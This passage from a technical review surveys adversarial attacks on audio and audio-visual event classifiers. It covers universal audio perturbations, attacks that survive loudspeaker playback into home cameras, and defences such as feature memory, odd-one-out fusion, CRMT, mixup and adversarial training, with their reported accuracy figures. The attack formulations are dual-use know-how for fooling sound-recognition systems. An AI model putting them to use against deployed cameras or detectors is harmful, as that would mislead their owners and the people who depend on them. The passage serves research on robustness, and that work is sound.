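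### One perturbation for many sounds

Someone standing near a home camera doesn't know which sound it will record next, so a perturbation computed for one clip is of little use. A universal perturbation avoids this problem. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) computed such perturbations for five waveform classifiers on UrbanSound8k, a set of city sounds in ten classes. Li, Ma and colleagues attacked AudioSet models in a similar way a year later.

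Their more successful method minimises the following over a batch of clips:

$$\text{SPL}(\delta)+c\cdot\max\big(M(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\big)$$

Here SPL is the perturbation's level in decibels, $M$ is the margin of the true class, and $c$ sets the trade-off between keeping the perturbation quiet and making the attack succeed. With $\kappa=0$, the search would stop lowering a clip's margin as soon as the label changed. Abdoli and colleagues set $\kappa=40$, so the search continues until the true class trails by 40 points, which allows for clips that respond less strongly to the perturbation.

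The experiment used 1,000 training clips to compute each perturbation and 874 other clips to test it. The last column below gives the average success rate on the other four models.

| Source model | Success on source model | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average success on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENVnet-V2 | 83.1% | 18.7 dB | 46.6% |
| 1D CNN Rand | 87.6% | 20.4 dB | 49.1% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 85.8% | 20.6 dB | 52.2% |
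| SincNet+VGG19 | 86.5% | 23.6 dB | 24.5% |
| SincNet | 91.9% | 30.0 dB | 15.0% |

Individual transfer rates ranged from 10.3% to 69.8%. The three loudest perturbations transferred best and the quietest transferred worst, so loudness probably explains part of the difference between source models. SincNet was so easy to fool that the search produced a perturbation too quiet to have much effect on the other models.

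The attacker needs little data, since perturbations computed from a single clip changed the label on an average of 69.8% of the test clips for one of the models. Abdoli and colleagues suggest that playing such perturbations over the air could have a strong impact, but the attacks they report are digital.

### From a loudspeaker to a microphone

In a digital attack, the classifier receives exactly $x_a+\delta_a$. In a room, the loudspeaker and the microphone strengthen some frequencies and weaken others, and the walls add delayed, quieter copies of the sound. The room impulse response $r$ describes these echoes, and convolving it with the perturbation, written $r*\delta_a$, gives what arrives at the microphone. With background noise $n$, an attacker who wants the perturbation to survive playback can solve

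$$\max_{\delta_a}\ \mathbb{E}_{r,n}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_a+r*\delta_a+n,\ x_v),\,y\big)\big]$$

The average covers many simulated rooms and noises, so the attacker doesn't have to know the real room. A universal attack would also average over clips, and over starting times because the classifier may begin its ten-second window at any point in the perturbation.

Timing matters because the perturbation has to combine with the event's own sound. For a 3,000 Hz tone, a delay of a sixth of a millisecond turns a peak into a trough. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes voice perturbations below 0.002 in L-infinity norm as especially fragile for this reason, and notes that most studies test only digitally. The smaller of Tian and Xu's waveform budgets, 0.06, is nominally 30 times that size. A perturbation that large might survive playback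 better, but people in the room would probably hear it.

Current work on sound events only partly tests whether attacks would survive being played through a loudspeaker. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attack detectors that mark when each event starts and stops. They perturb three seconds of a recording to insert an event, such as a dog barking, or delete one, such as a door opening. The attack changed 81.8% of the targeted moments on an older detector and 91.8% on a newer one. Adding random noise to the perturbed recordings reduced these figures to 80.3% and 80.9%. Lowering the sampling rate and raising it again reduced them to 72.0% and 50.9%. These tests leave out the echo and timing errors that a loudspeaker would add.

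Speech research has gone further. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) reported 100% success against a speech recogniser through loudspeakers and radio. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested recordings played to phones indoors. The word error rate, roughly the share of words the recogniser gets wrong, was 7.45% for clean recordings and 78.23% for perturbed ones, so playback alone caused few errors. However, the phone faced the loudspeaker, which played the speech and the perturbation as one recording. An attacker near a barking dog would play only the perturbation, and the bark would reach the microphone by a different path.

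The effect of the room is hard to predict. The attack in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) optimises one perturbation over more than 700 simulated rooms. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) found little difference between simulating one room and simulating 128, which suggests the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone may matter more than the room. Real playback also gave substantially worse results than simulation. In *Imperio* (2019), an attack tested in three real rooms worked best in the one with the most echo.

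Some types of background noise can stop an attack. *AS2T* (2022) simulated over-the-air attacks on speaker recognition. With white noise, the success rate fell from 69.7% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels to 1.3% at 0 decibels, but with a babble of voices it was still 73.4% at 0 decibels. A perturbation that works in a quiet house might therefore fail next to a fan, and testing with only one type of noise could be misleading.

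People may also hear the perturbation at a different volume from the one the microphone receives, because sound in open air drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance from the source doubles. If the loudspeaker is four metres from the microphone and one metre from a neighbour, the neighbour hears the perturbation about 12 decibels louder than the microphone records it. Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026), in *Room for Error*, therefore propose two signal-to-noise ratios, one at the source and one at the victim. Their more than eight million evaluations concern speech recognition, but the distinction applies to any microphone.

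*SoundBreak*, published at the ACL conference in 2026, is the closest of these studies to audio-visual event classification. Its audio-only attacks, with success rates of up to 96%, remained effective under simulated room echo. Transfer between models was limited. In the preprint, one perturbation overturned 10.3% of VideoLLaMA2's correct answers but less than 5% on two other models. That attack was weak even on its source model, so there was little to transfer. The strongest attacks don't carry over directly to event classifiers either, because the attacked models pass sound and video to a language model that answers questions. A wrong answer may come from the audio encoder, from how the language model weighs the streams, or from a question that depends heavily on the sound. An event classifier has a fixed list of classes and a much smaller network after its encoders. The researchers also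 tested a perturbation on PANNs, an AudioSet sound classifier, but they measured only how far its features moved, not whether its labels changed.

### What it takes to reach a camera

An attacker in the room can alter all of the audio more easily than the whole video frame. One loudspeaker can add sound throughout the recording, even from behind a sofa or around a corner. Each camera pixel records light from one direction, so changing the entire frame by a few grey levels would require control of the light from everything in view, or access to the lens or the video link.

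In a physical attack on a camera, the attacker usually has to place a printed image or object where the camera can see it. Abdoli and colleagues mention earlier work in which printed adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being photographed, and in which objects fooled one from several viewpoints. Such an object covers only part of the frame but can change that part completely, so it doesn't fit the small-perturbation limits used in the video-only experiments. Those experiments therefore can't show how well a printed object would work against an audio-visual classifier.

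A loudspeaker can add sound but can't easily remove any, and the perturbation has to be loud enough at the microphone to compete with the sound of the event. A perturbation with more energy than the original sound, like the most successful one in *SoundBreak*, would be obvious to anyone nearby, although the paper argues that audio tampering is harder to detect than visual tampering.

These differences disappear for an attacker who uploads a file or has taken over the camera's connection. An attacker with only a loudspeaker can't use the joint attacks of Zhang and colleagues or any video-only attack, so which stream is weaker matters less to them. The Kinetics-Sounds classifier of Li, Qu and colleagues withstood the audio-only attack but not the video-only one, so it might be hard to fool with a loudspeaker across the room but easy to fool with an edited upload.

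## Which defences protect against an attack on one stream?

Several defences reduce the damage from a single-stream attack, but none fully restores clean accuracy. Yang and colleagues compared several on the same Kinetics-Sounds classifier. With their best method, accuracy was 76.2% on clean clips, 69.8% when the attacker perturbed the video and 46.4% when the attacker perturbed the audio. Most of the defences change how the classifier is trained, while others add a step that repairs or discards a stream's features before fusion.

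### Dissimilar features and a memory of clean ones

Tian and Xu combine a new training loss with a repair step. The loss adds the cosine similarity between a clip's audio and video features to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}+\frac{f_a\cdot f_v}{\|f_a\|_2\,\|f_v\|_2}$$

Training therefore pushes the two feature vectors apart. Tian and Xu expect this to make each stream's features cluster more tightly by class, so that an attacker has to move them further to reach another class.

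The reason dissimilarity has this effect is unclear. Both encoders output only zeros and positive numbers, so the similarity is lowest when no position is nonzero in both feature vectors. The loss may simply make the features sparser. A loss that rewards similarity also raised accuracy under the joint attack on MIT-MUSIC, from 15.38% to 31.73%, though it hardly changed the single-stream results.

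The repair step uses a memory of features from clean training clips, stored as the columns of a matrix $M_a$ for audio and $M_v$ for video. For audio features $f_a$ that may have been attacked, the classifier solves

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \|f_a-M_a\alpha\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The second term sets most of the coefficients in $\alpha$ to zero, so $M_a\alpha$ rebuilds the features from a few stored examples. If the stored vectors were orthogonal and had length one, the solution would shrink every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ (0.05 at the paper's setting) and set any smaller ones to zero. This would eliminate a perturbation spread thinly over many directions. But if the attacker has moved a dog's features close to those of a siren, the stored siren examples will rebuild the wrong features accurately. The classifier also averages the rebuilt features with the original ones, so half of any perturbation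 remains.

The table gives accuracy in percent on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM with a budget of 0.06 per stream.

| Defence | Clean | Audio-only | Video-only | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Feature memory | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| Dissimilarity loss | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| Both | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |

With both the dissimilarity loss and the memory, the classifier labels 76 of the 104 videos correctly under the audio-only attack, up from 54, and 56 under the video-only attack, up from 47. The dissimilarity loss provides most of the protection for the audio, and the memory helps more with the video frame.

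The difference between the streams is clearer under the stronger MIM attack. On Kinetics-Sounds, the full defence raises accuracy from 11.18% to 44.72% under the audio-only attack, but only from 9.63% to 16.04% under the video-only attack. On AVE, it raises accuracy from 15.17% to 52.99% for audio and from 10.20% to 14.43% for video. Under the joint attack, the defended classifier still gets only about one clip in ten right on either dataset. The defence may work partly by making the classifier rely less on the sound, although the defended classifier's clean accuracy on AVE (71.39%) is still above the frame-only model's (65.17%).

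### How a defence can look robust by ignoring a stream

Audio-only attacks cannot affect a classifier that ignores the sound. The prototype conformity loss (PCL), one of the baselines that Tian and Xu tested, produces a classifier close to that. On MIT-MUSIC, the PCL classifier scores 83.65% on clean videos and 81.73% under the audio-only FGSM attack, a difference of two videos. It scores 37.50% under the video-only attack, and perturbing the sound as well makes it misclassify one more video. On clean videos, it classifies only two more correctly than the frame-only model.

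Averaging accuracy over the three attacks hides this. PCL averages 51.91% and the dissimilarity loss alone 50.96%, although the classifier trained with the dissimilarity loss gets eight more clean videos right. Tian and Xu therefore propose a relative improvement score, which also counts clean accuracy:

$$RI=(\text{clean}+\text{average under attack})_{\text{defended}}-(\text{clean}+\text{average under attack})_{\text{undefended}}$$

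For PCL on MIT-MUSIC, this gives (83.65 + 51.91) − (88.46 + 37.50) = 9.60. The full defence scores 20.83.

The score's penalty for lower clean accuracy is too weak when attacks are strong. The audio-only attack is one of three in the average, so a classifier immune to it gains a third of the accuracy it would otherwise have lost to that attack. On Kinetics-Sounds under MIM, the frame-only model is 54.90 points more accurate than the undefended classifier when the sound is perturbed. This adds 18.30 to its score, while its lower clean accuracy subtracts only 6.34. It scores 12.49 overall despite having no defence. In the same test, PCL scores 19.44, higher than the full defence at 15.45. Tian and Xu conclude that evaluations should penalise biased models more heavily.

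Comparing PCL with the attacked frame-only model shows that PCL offers some real protection. On Kinetics-Sounds, the video-only MIM attack leaves PCL with 20.26% accuracy and the frame-only model with 5.77%, so PCL has made the video stream harder to attack. On AVE, the accuracies are 7.21% and 5.22%, and most of PCL's apparent robustness there comes from ignoring the sound.

### Excluding the stream that disagrees

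Karren Yang and colleagues keep the encoders fixed and replace the fusion step with one that can leave out a stream. A small "odd-one-out" network compares the features $z_1,\dots,z_k$ of the $k$ streams and outputs $k+1$ probabilities. Each of the first $k$ is the probability that the attacker has perturbed that stream, and the last is the probability that all the streams are clean. There are also $k+1$ small fusion networks. Network $e_i$ combines every stream except stream $i$, and $e_{k+1}$ combines them all. The probabilities $o_i$ then weight the results:

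$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o_i(z)\,e_i(z)$$

If the odd-one-out network assigns a very high probability to the audio being perturbed, the defence gives nearly all the weight to the fusion network that doesn't receive audio. During training, the researchers perturb one stream of each clip at a time, using PGD against the current version of the defended model. The odd-one-out network learns to identify the perturbed stream, and the fusion networks learn to classify the clip correctly.

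The table shows action accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens in percent. Gated fusion, an earlier design that multiplies each stream's features by a learned factor, was trained here on the same kind of attacks. The last column shows how often the odd-one-out network gives the right answer, where random guessing would score 25%.

| Attacked input | Undefended | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out | Attacked input left out | Right answer from odd-one-out network |
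|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.6 | 31.4 | n/a | 66.8 |
| Frames | 0.0 | 6.2 | 16.8 | 21.9 | 73.4 |
| Optical flow | 0.0 | 14.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 | 88.6 |
| Audio | 0.0 | 7.0 | 22.1 | 25.6 | 84.7 |

Under an audio-only attack, the defended model achieves most of the performance of a model that doesn't use audio. The defence also doesn't reduce performance on clean clips. The odd-one-out network wrongly flags a stream in a third of them, but leaving out one of three clean inputs usually does little harm.

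When the researchers replaced the odd-one-out network with random choices, action accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens fell to 0.0% under every attack, so detection is essential there. Detection mattered less for judging film reviews, where the version with random choices scored 74.5% under the audio attack and the trained version scored 73.2%. This suggests that most of the protection came from training the fusion networks on attacked examples. The trained version was still better on clean reviews and under the other attacks.

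The weights may be a weak point because they rarely reach exactly zero. If an attacker lowers the probability that the sound is false from 0.99 to 0.90, the other fusion networks, which all use the perturbed sound, receive ten times as much weight.

### Which of two streams is false?

With only two streams, disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which stream to discard. Suppose an attacker perturbs the sound of a barking dog so that the audio features indicate a siren while the video still indicates a dog. A third stream that also indicated a dog would single out the audio as the odd one out. Without a third stream, the result looks the same as for a clip of a real siren whose frames an attacker has altered to resemble a dog. If the perturbed features were indistinguishable from natural ones, both clips would reach the fusion step as the same pair of vectors. Any rule that used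 only those vectors would treat the clips alike and get at least one of them wrong.

The sound and picture also mismatch in some clean clips, for instance when a siren passes off-screen while the camera shows a dog. Tian and Xu note that the sound and picture of some Kinetics-Sounds videos may not be completely related. A two-stream detector would have to distinguish these clips from attacked ones.

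Detection could still work if an attack leaves traces within the stream, and the results on EPIC-Kitchens suggest that attacks sometimes do. When Karren Yang and colleagues gave the odd-one-out network only the predictions of single-stream models, it identified the attacked stream in 41% to 55% of cases, compared with 73% to 89% with the full features. So the network uses more than disagreement about the label, and may have learned to recognise perturbed features. An attacker who knows about the detector could search for perturbations that don't leave those traces.

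Defences for speech and speaker recognition check the sound without using a second stream. Wen and colleagues describe one that adds a little noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic data. Another transcribes processed versions of a recording with several speech recognisers and compares the transcripts. An event classifier could similarly compare its audio-only labels before and after such processing. If the label changed from "siren" to "dog barking", the sound would be more likely than the video to have been attacked. Wen and colleagues warn that the computation these defences require makes them less practical.

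Even with a perfect detector, a two-stream classifier that discards the attacked stream has only one stream left. On Kinetics-Sounds, Tian and Xu's frame-only model is nearly twice as accurate as their sound-only model. Discarding the attacked stream would therefore protect the classifier much better against audio-only attacks than against video-only ones.

A third stream would help only if the attacker could not alter it as well, which rules out optical flow computed from the attacked frames. The odd-one-out design also has no correct output for a joint attack, because it allows for at most one false stream. Zhang, Liang and colleagues list it as a baseline for two-stream classifiers but do not discuss any results for it.

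### Mixing training clips

Mixup trains a classifier on blends of clips. A blend might contain 70% of a dog clip and 30% of a siren clip, in both sound and picture, with the label divided in the same proportions. This encourages the scores to change gradually between classes. Li, Qu and colleagues blend only clips from classes that have a density above 8 and low convexity, meaning that the classifier assigns fewer than half of the mixtures made within the class to that class.

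To calculate density, they find the centre of a class's features, the distance $R$ to the furthest of its $n$ clips, and the distance $R_\tau$ that contains a fraction $\tau$ of them. They divide the number of clips between the two distances by the difference in log volume of the two balls. In $d$ dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power $d$, so the formula simplifies to

$$\rho=\frac{(1-\tau)\,n}{d\,\ln(R/R_\tau)}$$

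The density therefore depends on both the number of clips and how closely they cluster. With $\tau=0.8$, $d=100$ and $R/R_\tau=1.2$, a class with 1,000 clips has a density of 11.0. A class with the same spread but 500 clips has a density of 5.5 and would fall below the threshold.

On AudioSet, this selective mixup raised mAP under the joint attack from 0.182 to 0.234 and lowered clean mAP only from 0.427 to 0.424. Adversarial training reached only 0.199 under attack and lowered clean mAP to 0.397, though its AUC was slightly higher than mixup's, at 0.900 against 0.891. On Kinetics-Sounds, mixup raised accuracy under the joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2%. Li, Qu and colleagues report no single-stream attacks on the mixup classifier, so the gain could have come from either stream.

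### Strengthening the less reliable stream

The two-step training of Yang and colleagues, CRMT, starts by changing the final layer. In an ordinary layer, the same weights determine both how a stream distinguishes the classes and how much influence it has. CRMT separates the two. Each stream $m$ has its own score $s_k^{(m)}$ for class $k$, computed with weight vectors that have length one and are orthogonal to each other. A separate factor $a_k^{(m)}$ sets the stream's influence:

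$$\tilde h_k(x)=a_k^{(a)}s_k^{(a)}+a_k^{(v)}s_k^{(v)}+\tilde b_k$$

The first training step adds a term to the classification loss that is large when either stream on its own fails to favour the true class $y$. For one clip the term is

$$\log\sum_{m}\sum_{k\neq y}\exp\big(s_k^{(m)}-s_y^{(m)}\big)$$

Suppose the audio score for "dog barking" is 4 points higher than for "siren", the only other class, and the video scores for the two are equal. The audio then contributes $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ to the sum and the video contributes 1. About 98% of this term's training signal therefore goes to the video, the stream that ordinary joint training would undertrain.

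The second step freezes everything except the influence factors, which it adjusts to raise the average of a lower bound on the perturbation needed to change a label. This bound is similar to the one derived earlier. In tests on UCF101, with colour frames and optical flow as the two streams, each step improved robustness, but the new final layer alone did not.

The benefit was much smaller in the VGGSound transformer. Its streams mix before the final layer, and Yang and colleagues could use only the first step. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 23.7% under the audio-only attack and fell from 43.1% to 42.8% under the video-only attack.

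### The defences on the same classifier

Yang and colleagues also trained their Kinetics-Sounds classifier with earlier defences, which allows a direct comparison. The table gives accuracy in percent under L2 PGD, with a budget of 1.0 for single-stream attacks and 0.5 for joint attacks. The last column shows accuracy when the classifier receives no sound.

| Training | Clean | Audio-only | Video-only | Joint | Audio removed |
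|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 64.3 | 11.0 | 61.6 | 26.8 | 23.0 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 62.7 | 31.4 | 57.6 | 37.6 | 23.9 |
| Mixup | 66.9 | 14.7 | 62.6 | 32.7 | 25.6 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 36.9 | 63.2 | 50.7 | 26.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 32.7 | 68.2 | 46.8 | 59.1 |
| CRMT with mixup | 74.4 | 32.0 | 70.4 | 49.1 | 56.6 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 46.4 | 69.8 | 60.2 | 62.6 |

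The audio-only column is the most informative because the video-only attack barely lowers even the undefended classifier's accuracy. The best overall method's 69.8% under the video-only attack mostly reflects its higher clean accuracy, since it loses more points under that attack than the undefended classifier does.

Part of CRMT's advantage under the audio-only attack also comes from better clean accuracy. Plain CRMT is 1.3 points more accurate than Tian and Xu's defence under that attack but 13.1 points more accurate on clean clips. Under the attack, plain CRMT keeps 43% of its clean accuracy, compared with 50% for Tian and Xu's defence, 56% for adversarial training and 61% for CRMT with adversarial training.

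Even the best method scores higher with no sound (62.6%) than with perturbed sound (46.4%). If an engineer could reliably detect the attack, muting the clip would recover another 16 points. Muting would not help the classifier defended by adversarial training alone, which depends so much on sound that it scores only 26.2% without it.

Adding CRMT to adversarial training helps much more on Kinetics-Sounds than on VGGSound. Under the joint attack on Kinetics-Sounds, it raises accuracy from 50.7% to 60.2%. On VGGSound, adversarial training alone reaches 40.9%, CRMT alone 12.4% and the combination 41.4%, so adversarial training provides nearly all of the protection on this larger dataset.

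### Training on progressively harder attacks

Adversarial training requires a lot of computation for video because the attacker has to find a perturbation for every moment of every clip. Zhang, Liang and colleagues reduce this computation by dividing each clip into segments and sampling moments from each. They use their attacks on persistent features and matching streams to find a single perturbation that works on those samples, then apply it to the whole segment. A larger sample makes the classifier more robust but takes longer to process, and each further increase in size improves robustness less.

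Training also runs in cycles of increasing difficulty. Each cycle starts by hiding only a little of the clip, switching off few units in the fusion layer, and using few attack steps. All three then increase together. This variety is meant to stop the classifier from learning to resist only one attack.

In one of the eight classifiers, hiding a fixed 20% of the clip and switching off 20% of the model's units raised the defence rate by 3.8% over ordinary adversarial training. Gradually raising both proportions from 5% to 20% instead added up to 1.4% more. Hiding or switching off too much was harmful, and switching off 40% of the units without hiding any of the clip reduced robustness.

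Across the eight classifiers, the full method was on average 2.28% more robust than the runner-up, CRMT with adversarial training. The group tested the defences with its own joint attack and trained its method with the same two attack terms, which may have given that method an advantage. The group reports no single-stream attacks on the defended classifiers, so the gain could be in the audio, the video or both.

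### Attacks designed against the defences

A defence that works against a standard attack may fail against an attacker who takes the defence into account. This matters most for defences that add a step when the classifier is in use, because the attacker may be able to deceive that step too.

Karren Yang and colleagues computed every perturbation in their main results with full knowledge of the defended model, including its odd-one-out network. In further tests, action accuracy was 20.8% to 23.5% when they perturbed the features directly and 17.5% to 27.7% under targeted attacks. But the main test used ten-step PGD, which the model had also faced in training. The attack was designed to increase only the classification loss, so one that also tried to mislead the odd-one-out network might work better.

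Tian and Xu do not say whether their attacker computed gradients through the feature memory. It could have, because the algorithm that rebuilds the features is differentiable. If the attacker ignored the memory, the results may overstate how well the full defence works. This doubt does not apply to the results for the dissimilarity loss alone, which does not require rebuilding features at test time.

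CRMT and mixup also change only the training, so PGD on the trained classifier already accounts for the whole defence, but it could still miss more effective perturbations. CRMT enlarges the lead of the true class, which can make the gradient of the classification loss very small and the search less reliable. An attack that lowers the lead directly would be a better test. Yang and colleagues tried a joint attack that shifts the combined features instead of raising the loss. Under this attack, accuracy was 34.0% for the undefended classifier, 55.6% for CRMT, 58.8% for adversarial training and 68.9% for CRMT combined with adversarial training.

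Tian and Xu's defence helped less against single-stream attacks when Yang and colleagues tested it. In the original experiments on Kinetics-Sounds, it raised accuracy by 33.5 points under the audio-only MIM attack and by 6.4 under the video-only attack. In Yang and colleagues' tests with L2 PGD, accuracy rose by 20.4 points under the audio-only attack and fell by 4.0 under the video-only attack. On UCF101, where neither stream was audio, the defence reduced accuracy under the joint attack from 43.1% to 24.3%. The classifiers and attacks differ, so the weaker results don't prove that the original ones were wrong.

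Li, Qu and colleagues found mixup at least as good as adversarial training on AudioSet, but under Yang and colleagues' joint attack on Kinetics-Sounds, mixup scored 32.7% and adversarial training 50.7%. Under the audio-only attack, mixup added only 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues don't say whether their version of mixup selected classes by density and convexity, so they may not have tested the selective method.

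The advantage of adversarial training held up better when Zhang, Liang and colleagues attacked several of these defences with their stronger joint attack. Methods that included it were 10.9% more robust than those that did not. VARMAT also builds on adversarial training, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed it around perturbed features rather than perturbed recordings.
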